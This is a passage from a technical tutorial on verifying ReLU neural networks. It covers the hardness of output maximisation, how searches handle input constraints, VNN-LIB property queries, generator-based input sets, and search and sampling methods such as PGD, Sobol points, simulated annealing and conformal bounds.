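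Finding the maximum of a network with one hidden layer and one output is therefore NP-hard. Sälzer and Lange proved this with a network of almost the same form. The construction also provides problems with known answers for testing verifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition used 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with 2 to 100 variables.

The proof depends on the ReLUs. If every unit returned its input unchanged, the problem would be only a linear program (*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*, 2026).

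### Why upper bounds may lack short proofs

The threshold question "does any input give an output of at least t?" also belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues argued that an input that reaches t proves a "yes", but they did not show that a short one always exists, and an input with endless digits could not be checked. Sälzer and Lange closed this gap by using the activation pattern as the proof. Given the pattern, a linear program finds a suitable input, and a standard theorem guarantees one whose length is polynomial in the size of the problem.

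For a linear model, a short list of multipliers always proves the maximum, but no similar guarantee is known for networks. If every true upper bound on a network's output had a proof of polynomial length, then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, which most complexity theorists think is false. Some true bounds may therefore have only very long proofs, which is a stronger obstacle than slow search.

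### Small boxes, rough answers and few inputs

A smaller input set does not make the problem easier in the worst case, because a network with large enough weights can fit all its complicated behaviour into a tiny box. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the problem remains hard on any polytope that is not flat, whatever the threshold, for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Sälzer and Lange prove that it is also hard when the weights and biases are restricted to three values, one negative, one positive and zero.

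Finding an approximate answer is sometimes easier than finding an exact one. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) gives the example of MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but a simple algorithm always gets at least half as many edges as the best division. The paper shows that the smallest input change that alters a network's classification is harder to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the size of this change, measured in the 1-norm, to within a factor of 0.99·ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, this factor is about 9.

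Froese and colleagues report that approximating the largest output within any factor is NP-hard. The SAT network's maximum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0 if not, so even an estimate correct to within a factor of a million is enough to tell which case holds. This argument fails if 100 is added to the output, because the two cases become 101 and at most 100, and an estimate correct to within a factor of two may not be enough to tell them apart. But *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes a network whose output always lies between 0 and 1. The output reaches 1 if the formula is satisfiable and is 0 everywhere if not, and even estimating its maximum to within 0.4 is NP-hard.

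These constructions need one input per variable, so they leave open whether networks with few inputs are easy. If the depth and the number of inputs are fixed, listing the regions takes polynomial time, but the number of inputs appears in the exponent. A network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each has at most 1.6 million regions with two inputs, and at most 63 billion with four. An algorithm that kept the number of inputs out of the exponent would be much better.

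Froese and colleagues show that such an algorithm is unlikely, even for one hidden layer. They start from a graph whose nodes have k colours and ask whether it contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. They give every node its own whole number and build a network with one input per colour. The output rises by 1 for each input that equals the number of a node of its colour, and by 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum equals the sum of two connected nodes' numbers. They choose the numbers to give every pair of nodes a different sum, so a sum identifies an edge. With three colours, the maximum is 6 if the graph contains three such nodes and at most 5 if it doesn't. The network needs only k inputs, however large the graph is.

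The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. If it is true, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, so no algorithm can be fundamentally faster than listing the regions.

The problem is NP-hard even for networks with one input if the number of layers is unlimited, because a single number can encode a whole assignment in its digits. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) uses base 4, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. The layers extract the digits and check one clause after another, and each layer needs at most three ReLUs.

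### What hardness does not show about trained networks

NP-hardness means no algorithm is fast on every network, unless P = NP. It does not show that any particular network is difficult. The networks in these proofs have weights copied from a formula or a graph, while training chooses weights to fit data. Sälzer and Lange argue that practical networks easily meet the structural conditions for hardness, such as having a hidden layer and both positive and negative weights. But easy networks can meet these conditions too, including the example network, which we solved by hand.

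The single-input construction is even further from practice. A formula with 100 variables needs an input with 200 binary digits, but a standard 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 binary digits of precision. A program could try all of the roughly four billion possible values of a 32-bit input.

Katz and colleagues expected their solver to perform badly in the worst case but found that it often did well. They tested it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allow up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90. The solver proved several safety properties because it could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. Those networks have only five inputs, so the result does not show that networks with thousands of inputs are manageable.

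### Cases that are easy

The problem is easy if few of the network's ReLUs can switch between on and off within the input set. If k of them can switch, the exact answer can be found by solving at most 2^k linear programs, or about a million for k = 20. The total number of ReLUs matters less, because a ReLU that stays on or stays off throughout the input set doesn't increase the number of linear programs.

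The problem is easier still for a network with one input and one hidden layer. Each ReLU switches on or off at no more than one point, and the output is linear between these points, so both extremes lie at switching points or at the ends of the interval. Finding them in a network with 1,000 ReLUs takes at most 1,002 evaluations.

A network is monotone if each input affects the output in only one direction, so that raising it either never lowers the output or never raises it, whatever the values of the other inputs. Over a box, where each input varies independently between a lower and an upper limit, two evaluations give the exact range. To find the maximum, we set the inputs that raise the output to their upper limits and the inputs that lower it to their lower limits. For the minimum, we do the opposite. Non-negative weights in every layer guarantee that the output never falls when an input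 rises. The method needs a box because a condition such as x1 + x2 ≤ 1 can prevent the inputs from all reaching the required limits at once.

Input-convex networks have non-negative weights in every layer after the first, which makes the output a convex function of the input. A single linear program finds the minimum over a box or polytope by replacing each ReLU with a variable z that must be at least 0 and at least the ReLU's input. z can then exceed the ReLU's output, but with non-negative weights a larger z never lowers the network's output, so the minimum is still correct. The example network is input-convex, and minimising z1 + z2 + z3 gives 0.

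An input-convex network reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. Checking every corner is practical for 10 inputs, which give 1,024 corners, but not for hundreds. A general shortcut is unlikely, because a special case is MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The network for a graph has one input x_u between −1 and 1 for each node u, and its output is the sum of |x_u − x_v| over all edges. Each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs, so the network is input-convex. Each corner splits the nodes into those with input −1 and those with input 1. An edge between the two groups adds 2 to the output and any other edge adds 0, so the maximum output is twice the largest possible number of edges between the groups.

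Checking whether a network is convex can also be hard. Froese and colleagues show that it takes polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer but is NP-hard for two or more. Designers who want an input-convex network therefore usually constrain the signs of the weights during training.

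## How is the search kept to inputs that have the required property?

A program that searches for extreme outputs must either correct candidates that leave the input set or build them so that they cannot leave.

### Limits, distances and linear constraints

A program generates inputs in a box by picking each coordinate between its two limits. If a later step moves a coordinate past a limit, clipping resets it to that limit. In the example network's box, clipping changes (1.3, 0.4) to (1, 0.4), the nearest point in the box. Moving a candidate to the nearest allowed point is called projection.

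For a Euclidean ball of radius r around c, projection moves a point x outside the ball straight towards the centre, to c + r(x − c)/‖x − c‖. Images usually have to stay within pixel limits as well. If the centre image is within them, the program can project the candidate into the ball and then clip its pixels to the limits. Clipping only brings pixels closer to their values in the centre image, so the result satisfies both conditions, though it may not be the nearest point that does.

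Sampling a surrounding box and discarding the points outside the ball is simpler, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. In ten dimensions, about one sample in 400 falls inside the ball, and in twenty, about one in 40 million.

Projecting a point x onto a polytope means finding the y that minimises ‖y − x‖² subject to Ay ≤ d, which is itself a small optimisation problem. Suppose we add the condition x1 + x2 ≤ 1 to the example network's box, and the candidate is (1.5, 0.5). The nearest allowed point is (1, 0). Enforcing the constraints one at a time gives a different point. Clipping to the box gives (1, 0.5), and moving from there to the nearest point on the line x1 + x2 = 1 gives (0.75, 0.25). Both points are allowed, but the network outputs 2 at (1, 0) and 1.5 at (0.75, 0.25).

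Another approach lets candidates leave the set but subtracts a penalty from the output when they do, which does not guarantee that the result has the required property. Suppose x1 may not exceed 0.5 in the example network. The largest allowed output is then 1.5, at (0.5, 1). If we subtract 50·(x1 − 0.5)² whenever x1 is above 0.5, the penalized output is largest at (0.51, 1), where the network's output is 1.51. Increasing the factor of 50 makes the violation smaller but never removes it. A penalty of k·(x1 − 0.5) removes it here if k is above 1, but the k required depends on how steeply the network's output rises, which we usually don't know.

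A search that uses penalties should finish by projecting its result onto the allowed input set and recomputing the output, because even small constraint violations can matter. Before 2026, the verification competition accepted counterexamples that broke the input constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this enlarged the input set, so one tool could prove that no counterexample existed while another submitted one that was accepted. Since 2026, submitted inputs have had to meet the constraints exactly.

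Solvers that find exact extremes already represent the network with linear inequalities and on/off variables, so a linear condition on the input can be added directly as another inequality.

### Changing the variables

The search doesn't need to correct inputs if it uses new variables whose values always give allowed inputs. Suppose the example network's inputs must satisfy x1 + x2 = 1. Random points in the box almost never do, but the allowed points are exactly (t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 1, so we can search over t instead. Substituting these points into the network gives 1 + ReLU(2t − 1), whose range is [1, 2]. Because the substitution is linear, we can add it to the network as a first layer, and then even a verifier that accepts only boxes can handle the problem.

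Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, used this method on a network that detects wildfires from the air. The network compares two infrared frames, and its confidence should not fall when the fire in the second frame gets brighter. For a background b and a fire pattern t, they added a layer that turns a single brightness s into the complete input b + s·t. The verifier then checked whether any brightness from 1 up to a chosen maximum gives a lower confidence than s = 1. It resolved every such query in under five minutes.

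This condition is weaker than monotonicity, because the network would still pass if the score rose between s = 1 and s = 2 and then fell, as long as it stayed above its starting value. The result also holds only for the backgrounds and patterns tested.

### Discrete inputs

Some inputs can take only certain values, such as 0 or 1 for the answer to a yes-or-no question. A program can try every combination if there are few such inputs. If there are many, it can round each candidate to allowed values, but it must then run the network again because rounding may change the output a lot.

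When an input may take only certain values, allowing all the values in between gives a valid but possibly loose outer bound. For example, ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) ranges over [0, 1] for x between −1 and 1, but is always 0 if x must be −1 or 1. A solver with whole-number variables can keep to the permitted values exactly. The SAT ReLU benchmark instead enforces them by requiring its second output to be zero.

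SobolBox, a search tool in the 2026 competition, has a mode for binary problems that rounds its samples and then runs an optimiser for discrete choices. This mode never reports that a property holds, because a random search cannot rule out the combinations it has not tried.

### Properties of pairs of inputs

Other properties compare the network's outputs on two inputs. A network is globally robust if similar inputs always give similar outputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which the outputs for any two inputs in a box must differ by at most δ if the inputs differ by at most ε in each coordinate.

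To check a property that limits how much the outputs for two inputs can differ, a verifier uses two copies of the network, one for each input, and maximises the difference between their outputs. The two inputs together form one input with twice as many coordinates, and the conditions on it are linear. *SMiLE* (2025) gives a solver linear constraints that bound both inputs (l ≤ x′, x″ ≤ u) and their difference, x′ − x″. Its search can stop at the first pair that violates the property and doesn't have to find the worst one.

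The two copies have to be bounded together. In the example network with ε = 0.1, the outputs can differ by at most 0.2, but bounding each copy separately gives the range [0, 2] for each, which allows a difference of 2. Tracking the difference at each ReLU gives a tighter bound. The input to each of the three ReLUs can change by at most 0.2, and a ReLU never enlarges a change, so the outputs differ by at most 0.6. Fukuda and colleagues tighten such bounds by branch and bound, splitting on whether a difference is positive or negative. Their method can still report a pair that is not a real violation, but running the network on both inputs reveals this.

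Monotonicity is also a property of pairs of inputs. The example network is not increasing in x1, because it outputs 1 at (−1, 0) and 0 at (0, 0). For ReLU networks, deciding whether a violating pair exists is NP-complete, so it is as hard in the worst case as a threshold question. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves this result, which was already known.

### Writing the property down

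VNN-LIB is the standard language for giving such properties to verifiers. A query describes the violation, and this one asks whether raising x1 can lower the example network's output:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (and (>= A[0] -1.0) (<= A[0] 1.0)))
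(assert (and (>= A[1] -1.0) (<= A[1] 1.0)))
(assert (<= C[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= C[0] A[0]))
(assert (== C[1] A[1]))
(assert (< D[0] B[0]))
```

A complete file also starts with a line that gives the language version. Numbering starts at zero, so A[0] is x1 and A[1] is x2 for one copy of the network. The second copy has the same x2 and an x1 at least as large, and the last line requires its output to be lower. The inputs A = (−1, 0) and C = (0, 0) meet these conditions.

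This query needs version 2.0 of the format, which Roy, Antony and colleagues describe in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026). Version 1.0 allowed only one network, with one input list and one output list. To compare two runs, users had to merge two copies of the network into one file. The verifier then could not share its bounds between the copies, and it checked the merged file instead of the one in use. In version 2.0, "equal-to" marks two copies of the same network, and "isomorphic-to" marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Queries can also refer to values inside the network and state which type of number the network uses.

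The VNN-LIB language has no sine or cosine functions. One competition benchmark checks predictions for an electrical grid against physical laws that contain these functions, so its designers built the calculation of the violations into the network.

A query can also contain a mistake that is hard to notice. If someone accidentally adds x1 + x2 ≥ 3 to the example network's box, no input satisfies the constraints, so the verifier will correctly find no violation, whatever the network does. Searching first for any input that meets the constraints reveals this mistake.

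### Realistic images

No short list of inequalities describes exactly the images that look like photographs of a runway. One substitute is to search a box, meaning a range of values for each pixel, that is large enough to contain every realistic image of interest. A bound proved over the box holds for all of those images, but an input that the search finds may be an image that no camera could take.

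The input set in the MetaRoom benchmark includes images that no camera position would produce. The task is to show that an image classifier's answer stays the same when a camera moves by up to 0.00001 metres or turns by up to 0.00025 degrees. Only one number changes, the distance or the angle, so the possible images form a curve. The benchmark replaces this curve with a 5,376-dimensional box, bounded by the lowest and highest value of each pixel along the curve. Within the box, every pixel can vary independently, as if each came from a different camera position.

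The other substitute is a generator, a network trained to produce images from a few numbers. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso et al., 2021) introduced the generator for the taxiing aircraft whose controller LinearizeNN tests. The generator was trained as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network is trained to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. Joining the generator to the controller replaces 128 pixel inputs with the aircraft's position and heading and two latent variables, which represent other variation in the image. The result is an ordinary network whose inputs range over a box, so Katz and colleagues could compute the smallest and largest steering commands for each small range of positions and headings to within 0.0001.

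Several competition benchmarks use generators in this way:

| Benchmark | Inputs | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 4 | Position, heading and 2 latent variables |
| cGAN | 5 | Distance to a vehicle ahead and 4 latent variables |
| Distribution shift | 792 | 784 pixels of a fixed digit and 8 numbers for the change to it |

In the cGAN benchmark, the generator produces an image of the road ahead with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Some of these networks have tens of millions of parameters but only five inputs. In the distribution-shift benchmark, the generator slants a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to show that a classifier still classifies it correctly.

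However, the result covers only the images that the generator can produce. For the taxiing problem, Katz and colleagues noticed flaws in images made from latent values near the edge of the range, so they reduced the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This removed flawed images but also made the input set smaller.

To measure what a generator misses, Katz and colleagues searched for the closest image it could make to each of their 10,000 training images. One candidate did badly because it had suffered mode collapse, meaning that it produced only a few kinds of image, in this case mostly views of the gaps between the dashes on the runway's centre line. A proof based on it would have left out most views of the dashes, so they chose a generator that they had trained to copy a larger one. The test can detect that a generator misses a kind of image only if the data includes that kind, and their images all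 came from a simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway.

It is also unclear what weather or light a latent range of ±0.8 represents. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) trains generators whose latent variables are physical quantities, so a box of latent values specifies a range of physical conditions. For greyscale images in an emergency-braking problem, the paper's generator scored 0.713 for structural similarity to held-out images, where 1 means identical. An earlier GAN with 14 times as many parameters scored 0.449.

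Akinwande and colleagues also settled all 10,000 cells of the braking problem with that GAN in place of the camera. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) had left 38% of them open. The result shows that their verifier is stronger, but it is weak evidence about how a car would behave with a real camera, because the GAN reproduces the scene so poorly. Even for their own generators, they have no proof that links the images to a camera's, and both the training and test images came from a simulator.

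If the physics is known, a generator can be trained to reproduce a formula instead of a collection of photographs. A distant fire covers less than one pixel, but the sensor's optics blur it over a 5 × 5 patch. Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the manufacturer's blur formula, which verifiers could not process directly. The network's four inputs are the fire's two coordinates within the pixel, the amount of blur and the brightness. Apart from the network's errors, this limits the search to patches that the optics could produce. Even with only four inputs, these queries were much harder to settle than queries that varied only the brightness.

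### Sentences

Text classifiers often take as input an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes from a sentence. A box around an embedding contains infinitely many points, but few of them are embeddings of real sentences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap. It is also hard to tell which sentences have embeddings in the box, because the model can't be run backwards to turn an embedding into a sentence.

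In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (2022), a verifier could prove that a classifier's answer was constant only within 0.001 of a sentence's embedding. The closest sentences in the data were 0.05 apart, so such a proof probably covers no sentence except the original. With 30 dimensions instead of 384, the verifier succeeded on two larger boxes, one containing six sentences and the other three. The sentences in each box were versions of the same question with different typing errors.

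Casadio and colleagues instead generate variants of a sentence, with changed letters, changed words or a new phrasing, and use the smallest box that contains all the embeddings. They also rotate the coordinates to make the boxes fit more tightly. To estimate how useful the boxes are, they count how many new variants fall inside them. Their boxes held more unseen sentences than boxes of equal width around single sentences, and verifiers could verify more of their boxes. The safeNLP benchmark uses boxes of this kind in 30 dimensions, for classifiers that recognise medical questions or questions about whether the user is talking to a machine.

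The variants can introduce errors by changing a message's meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a message in which a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If its embedding is inside the box, proving that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box also proves that it gets this sentence wrong.

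### Finding all inputs that give a certain output

The reverse task is to find every input whose output meets a given condition, a set called the condition's preimage. An engineer might use it to find all the positions from which a controller would steer a vehicle into an obstacle. The exact preimage is usually too complicated to compute, so Kotha, Brix and colleagues compute a simpler region that provably contains it (*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*).

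Their method proves limits of the form c·x ≥ m for chosen directions c. If the condition is f(x) ≥ t, we can pick any number γ ≥ 0 and minimise

c·x + γ(t − f(x))

over the whole box. In the preimage the second term is never positive, so this minimum is at most the smallest value of c·x there, and any lower bound on it is a valid m. The expression is itself the output of a network that also carries its inputs through to the end, so ordinary bounding methods apply.

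For example, we can look for the smallest x1 at which the example network outputs at least 1.5. Over the whole box, the best choice, γ = 2, gives only the bound x1 ≥ 0. We can get a tighter bound by splitting the box at x1 = 0. The output never exceeds 1 in the left half, so that half contains none of the preimage. In the right half, γ = 1 gives x1 ≥ 0.5, which is exact because the network outputs 1.5 at (0.5, 1).

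The preimage therefore lies in the rectangle with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −1 and 1. The rectangle's area is 1 and the preimage's is 0.5625, a ratio of about 1.8. Limits in other directions cannot reduce this ratio, because all four corners of the rectangle belong to the preimage. Enclosing the parts above and below x2 = 0 separately lowers the ratio to about 1.3.

Kotha and colleagues tested their method on a small controlled system, looking for the states that lead to an obstacle up to ten steps later. Their regions had a ratio of 1.46, compared with 4,021 for the previous best method, and took less than half the time to compute. They estimated these ratios from a million samples, but they proved that the regions contain the preimage. Every state that can lead to the obstacle at a given step is therefore inside the region for that step, which may also include states that cannot.

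## How are inputs found that push the output to an extreme?

Most search programs start at an allowed input and change it repeatedly to raise the output, or to lower it to find the minimum. Every allowed input they try is a witness that the network can produce a particular output, so a search can widen the inner estimate, but it can't prove an outer bound.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent repeats one step:

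x ← P(x + η·∇f(x)).

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient at the current input, η is the step size, and P projects the result back onto the input set. If the set is a box, P clips each coordinate to its bounds.

In the example network, the gradient is the sum of the weights of the ReLUs that are on. The three ReLUs have weights (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 0). At (0.5, 0) only the first two are on, so the gradient is (2, 0). For deeper networks, programs use backpropagation, which works from the output back to the input and multiplies the slopes of successive layers. One pass gives the slope for every input and takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network, even with 150,528 inputs.

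With a step size of 0.1, three starting points give three different answers:

| Start | Gradient | Next inputs | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | (2, 0) | (0.7, 0), (0.9, 0), (1, 0) | 2 |
| (−0.75, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−0.95, 0), (−1, 0) | 1 |
| (−0.25, 0) | (0, 0) | none | 0 |

The first run reaches the true maximum. The second stops at a local maximum, where no small allowed step raises the output, and the third never moves.

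The usual remedy is to restart from many random points and keep the best result. With small steps, 68.75% of the starting points in this box lead to the maximum, 2. Another 25%, those with x1 below −0.5, lead to 1, and the remaining 6.25% stay at 0. Five random starts therefore find the maximum with probability 1 − 0.3125⁵, or about 99.7%. For a large network nobody knows these percentages, and there may be almost no starting points that lead to a narrow peak.

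The fast gradient sign method takes one large step by applying the box rule to the gradient at the starting point. This gives the exact maximum of a linear model, but on a network the step can overshoot. For example, the function ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) has its maximum of 1 at x = 0. At x = −0.5, the output is 0.5 and the slope is positive, but a step to the upper limit, x = 1, lowers the output to 0.

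Taking many small sign steps and projecting after each one avoids most of this overshooting. Weng, Zhang and colleagues attacked eleven image classifiers this way in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). Fifty steps were enough for most, but one digit classifier trained with defensive distillation, which makes gradients very small, needed 500. Attack papers call these methods projected gradient descent (PGD) because the papers usually minimise an objective instead of maximising an output. SuperSimple, the deliberately simple tool in the 2026 verification competition, runs PGD before it attempts a proof.

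L-BFGS estimates how the function curves from the changes in the gradient over the last few steps, and uses this estimate to set the direction and length of the next step. It stores only the recent steps, because a full table of the curvature would hold about 23 billion numbers for 150,528 inputs. A variant, L-BFGS-B, keeps the input within a box. *SOCRATES* (2020), a platform for analysing networks, uses L-BFGS-B by default. The platform converts a property into a loss that measures how far an input is from violating the property, and minimises that loss. L-BFGS can still stop at a local maximum, and it can't leave (−0.25, 0), because the gradient there is zero.

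A gradient-based search can also stall because of the objective it maximises. In logistic regression, for example, 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds the probability for a score of 40 to exactly 1 and its slope to 0, so a search that maximises the probability stops there. Maximising the score instead avoids this.

### Activation maximisation

The same search can show what a unit inside the network responds to. In activation maximisation, researchers pick a unit, start from random noise or a photograph, and change the input to make the unit's value as large as possible. They usually maximise the value before the ReLU, because the value after it has zero gradient when the unit is off.

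No search is necessary for a first-layer unit, because its value before the ReLU is a linear function of the input and the box rule gives the best input. The first unit of the example network responds most strongly to (1, 1), and the third to any input with x1 = −1. Deeper units require a search, which often produces patterns that look like noise when it runs over a box of pixels. Researchers therefore add a penalty for rough images or search over the inputs of an image generator. The resulting picture depends partly on the penalty or generator, so it is weaker evidence about the unit than the value the unit takes on it.

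### Search without gradients

Some users can run a network but can't see its weights. They can estimate the gradient by changing each input slightly, one at a time, and rerunning the network, but each gradient then takes one extra run per input.

Even when gradients are available, they can be useless. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as when a network's gradients don't help to find adversarial examples, even though such examples exist. Rounding the inputs before they enter the network is enough to cause this, because the output then changes in jumps and the gradient between jumps is zero.

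The simplest search without gradients evaluates the network at many points and keeps the best. Random points leave clusters and holes, so many programs spread them more evenly. Latin hypercube sampling divides each input's range into n equal slices and puts exactly one of n points in each slice. Sobol sampling uses a fixed sequence in which each new point falls in a gap between earlier ones. Scaled to the example network's box, the first eight Sobol points are:

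| Point | Output | Point | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (−0.25, −0.25) | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.5 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | (0.25, −0.75) | 1 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (−0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 |

The inner estimate is [0, 1] after four points and [0, 1.5] after eight. Gradient ascent from the best point, (0.75, 0.75), then leads to (1, 1), where the output is 2.

A program can also use the results so far to decide where to sample next. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) labels the k samples with the highest outputs as positive and the rest as negative, learns from these labels, and samples again.

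Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of inputs, called particles, through the input set. Each particle has a velocity v, which the program updates at every step:

v ← a·v + b·r₁·(p − x) + c·r₂·(g − x).

Here x is the particle's position, p is the best input it has visited, and g is the best input that any particle has visited. The constants a, b and c weight the three terms, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the swarm consists of the three starting points from the gradient example. Their outputs are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the two points from which gradient ascent failed now move towards (0.5, 0). The method can still fail if the whole swarm gathers around a local maximum before any particle gets near the highest one.

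### Why SobolBox's "no violation" is not a proof

SobolBox combines several of these methods to look for violations of a property. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version first checks a set of Sobol points. If none is a violation, it uses particle swarms and L-BFGS-B to refine the points with the most extreme outputs. It then checks the refined points and searches near them for violations. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the 2025 version, which relied on L-BFGS-B for refinement.

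The tool is based on the assumption that violations are most likely near the extremes. If the property is a limit on one output, this is true by definition, because the maximum output breaks the limit if any output does. The assumption is less reliable for properties that compare outputs, because one class's score can exceed another's at an input where neither score is extreme.

SobolBox supplies a witness when it reports a violation, but it relies on an inner estimate when it reports none, like the tool in *BoxRL-NNV*. A program that stopped after four points in the table above would estimate the range as [0, 1] and wrongly conclude that the output can't exceed 1.2. The developer calls SobolBox's reports of no violation "high-confidence but unsound".

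Guessing "no violation" can still be worthwhile in a competition where a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The guess gains points on average if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. An engineer who needs a guarantee can't rely on that average, because the networks on which the guess fails may be the dangerous ones.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse input, which lets it leave a local extreme. Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, apply it to output ranges over a box. Their method, which dates from 2024, works as follows when the aim is to find the minimum:

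1. Add random Gaussian noise to the current input.
2. If a coordinate leaves the box, reflect it back inside. With limits of −1 and 1, a value of 1.3 becomes 0.7.
3. If the new output is lower, accept the new input. If it is higher by Δ, accept it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is the "temperature".
4. After a fixed number of steps, lower T and continue.

The program records the lowest output it has found. It accepts a step that raises the output by 0.5 about 61% of the time at T = 1, but only about 0.7% of the time at T = 0.1, so it moves widely at first and settles as T falls. Steps that cross the boundary are reflected back inside, because clipping them would make points collect on the boundary.

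Rojas and colleagues prove that the output approaches the true minimum as the number of steps goes to infinity. They give no convergence rate, so the theorem doesn't show how far the output is from the minimum after a finite number of steps. Plain random sampling has a similar guarantee, since it eventually lands arbitrarily close to every point of the box.

They tested the method on networks that they had trained to imitate three functions with known minima:

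| Function | Inputs | Minimum of the function | Network's mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 2 | 0 | 1.007 |
| Drop-Wave | 2 | −1 | 0.022 |
| (x² − 1)² + (y² − 1)² + (z² − 1)² | 3 | 0 | 1.416 |

The first two functions have many local minima, and the third has eight equally low ones. Rojas and colleagues report that the search approached the original function's known minimum each time, but the networks' own minima are unknown. A network that is wrong by 1 on average could easily have a minimum some way from 0, and a search that stopped near 0 would then have failed. The Drop-Wave result is better evidence, because that network fits its function closely. All three problems are also small enough that a grid of a million points would cover the box with 1,000 values for each of the two inputs.

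Rojas and colleagues motivate the method by saying that a network provides no local information such as gradients, which is true only without access to the weights. They compare it with a version of simulated annealing that can leave the box, which is a weak comparison because any method for this problem has to stay inside. A comparison with gradient ascent from many random starts would be more informative.

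### What random samples can show

Random samples do support one kind of guarantee. Suppose we draw n independent inputs uniformly from the box, and none gives an output above some level t. Let p be the share of the box where the output is above t. Each sample misses this part with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p were 0.1% or more, this probability would be at most 0.999ⁿ, which falls below one in a million when n reaches ln(1,000,000)/−ln(0.999), or about 13,800. If that many samples give no output above t, we can conclude that less than 0.1% of the box gives outputs above t, using a method with at most a one-in-a-million chance of error. The guarantee also holds if we set t afterwards to the highest output in the sample.

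The number 13,800 doesn't depend on the network's size or on how many inputs it has. But the formula requires independent samples, so it doesn't apply to Sobol points or to points that an optimiser has chosen.

The guarantee also says nothing about the maximum. For one input x between −1 and 1, take

(H/w)·[ReLU(x − c + w) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)].

A network of three ReLUs can output a triangular spike of height H on a small part of the input interval and 0 elsewhere. If the spike covers 0.01% of the interval, 13,800 points drawn uniformly at random all miss it about 25% of the time. The sampled outputs are then all 0, however large H is.

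To turn a result about a share of the box into a bound on the maximum, we need a proved limit on how fast the output can change. In the example network, changing each input by at most r changes the output by at most 2r, so every point within 0.1 of the best point in each input gives an output within 0.2 of the maximum. These points fill at least (0.1/2)² = 0.25% of the box, even if the best point is at a corner. With about 5,500 random samples, the chance of missing all of them is about one in a million. If at least one sample is among them, the maximum is at most 0.2 above the best sampled output. With ten inputs and the same limit on the rate of change, the share would be 0.05¹⁰, and we would need about 140 trillion samples.

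*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the number of samples needed for a related problem, estimating the whole set of states that a physical system can reach so that no point of the set is farther than r from the estimate. For a system with n state variables, the number of independent samples must grow roughly like 1/rⁿ in the worst case, no matter what program processes them. The proof doesn't cover searches that choose each sample based on earlier ones. In experiments, such a search needed fewer samples, but the number still grew with n in the same way.

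### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction is another way to turn samples into a guarantee about probability. To bound a network's output, a program chooses a centre, such as the average output on some training inputs. It then draws m new inputs, called the calibration set, measures how far each output is from the centre, and sorts these distances. If it uses the ℓ-th smallest distance as the half-width of an interval around the centre, the output for another random input lies inside with probability at least ℓ/(m + 1). For a network with several outputs, *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes scores that replace these distances and produce a box instead of an interval.

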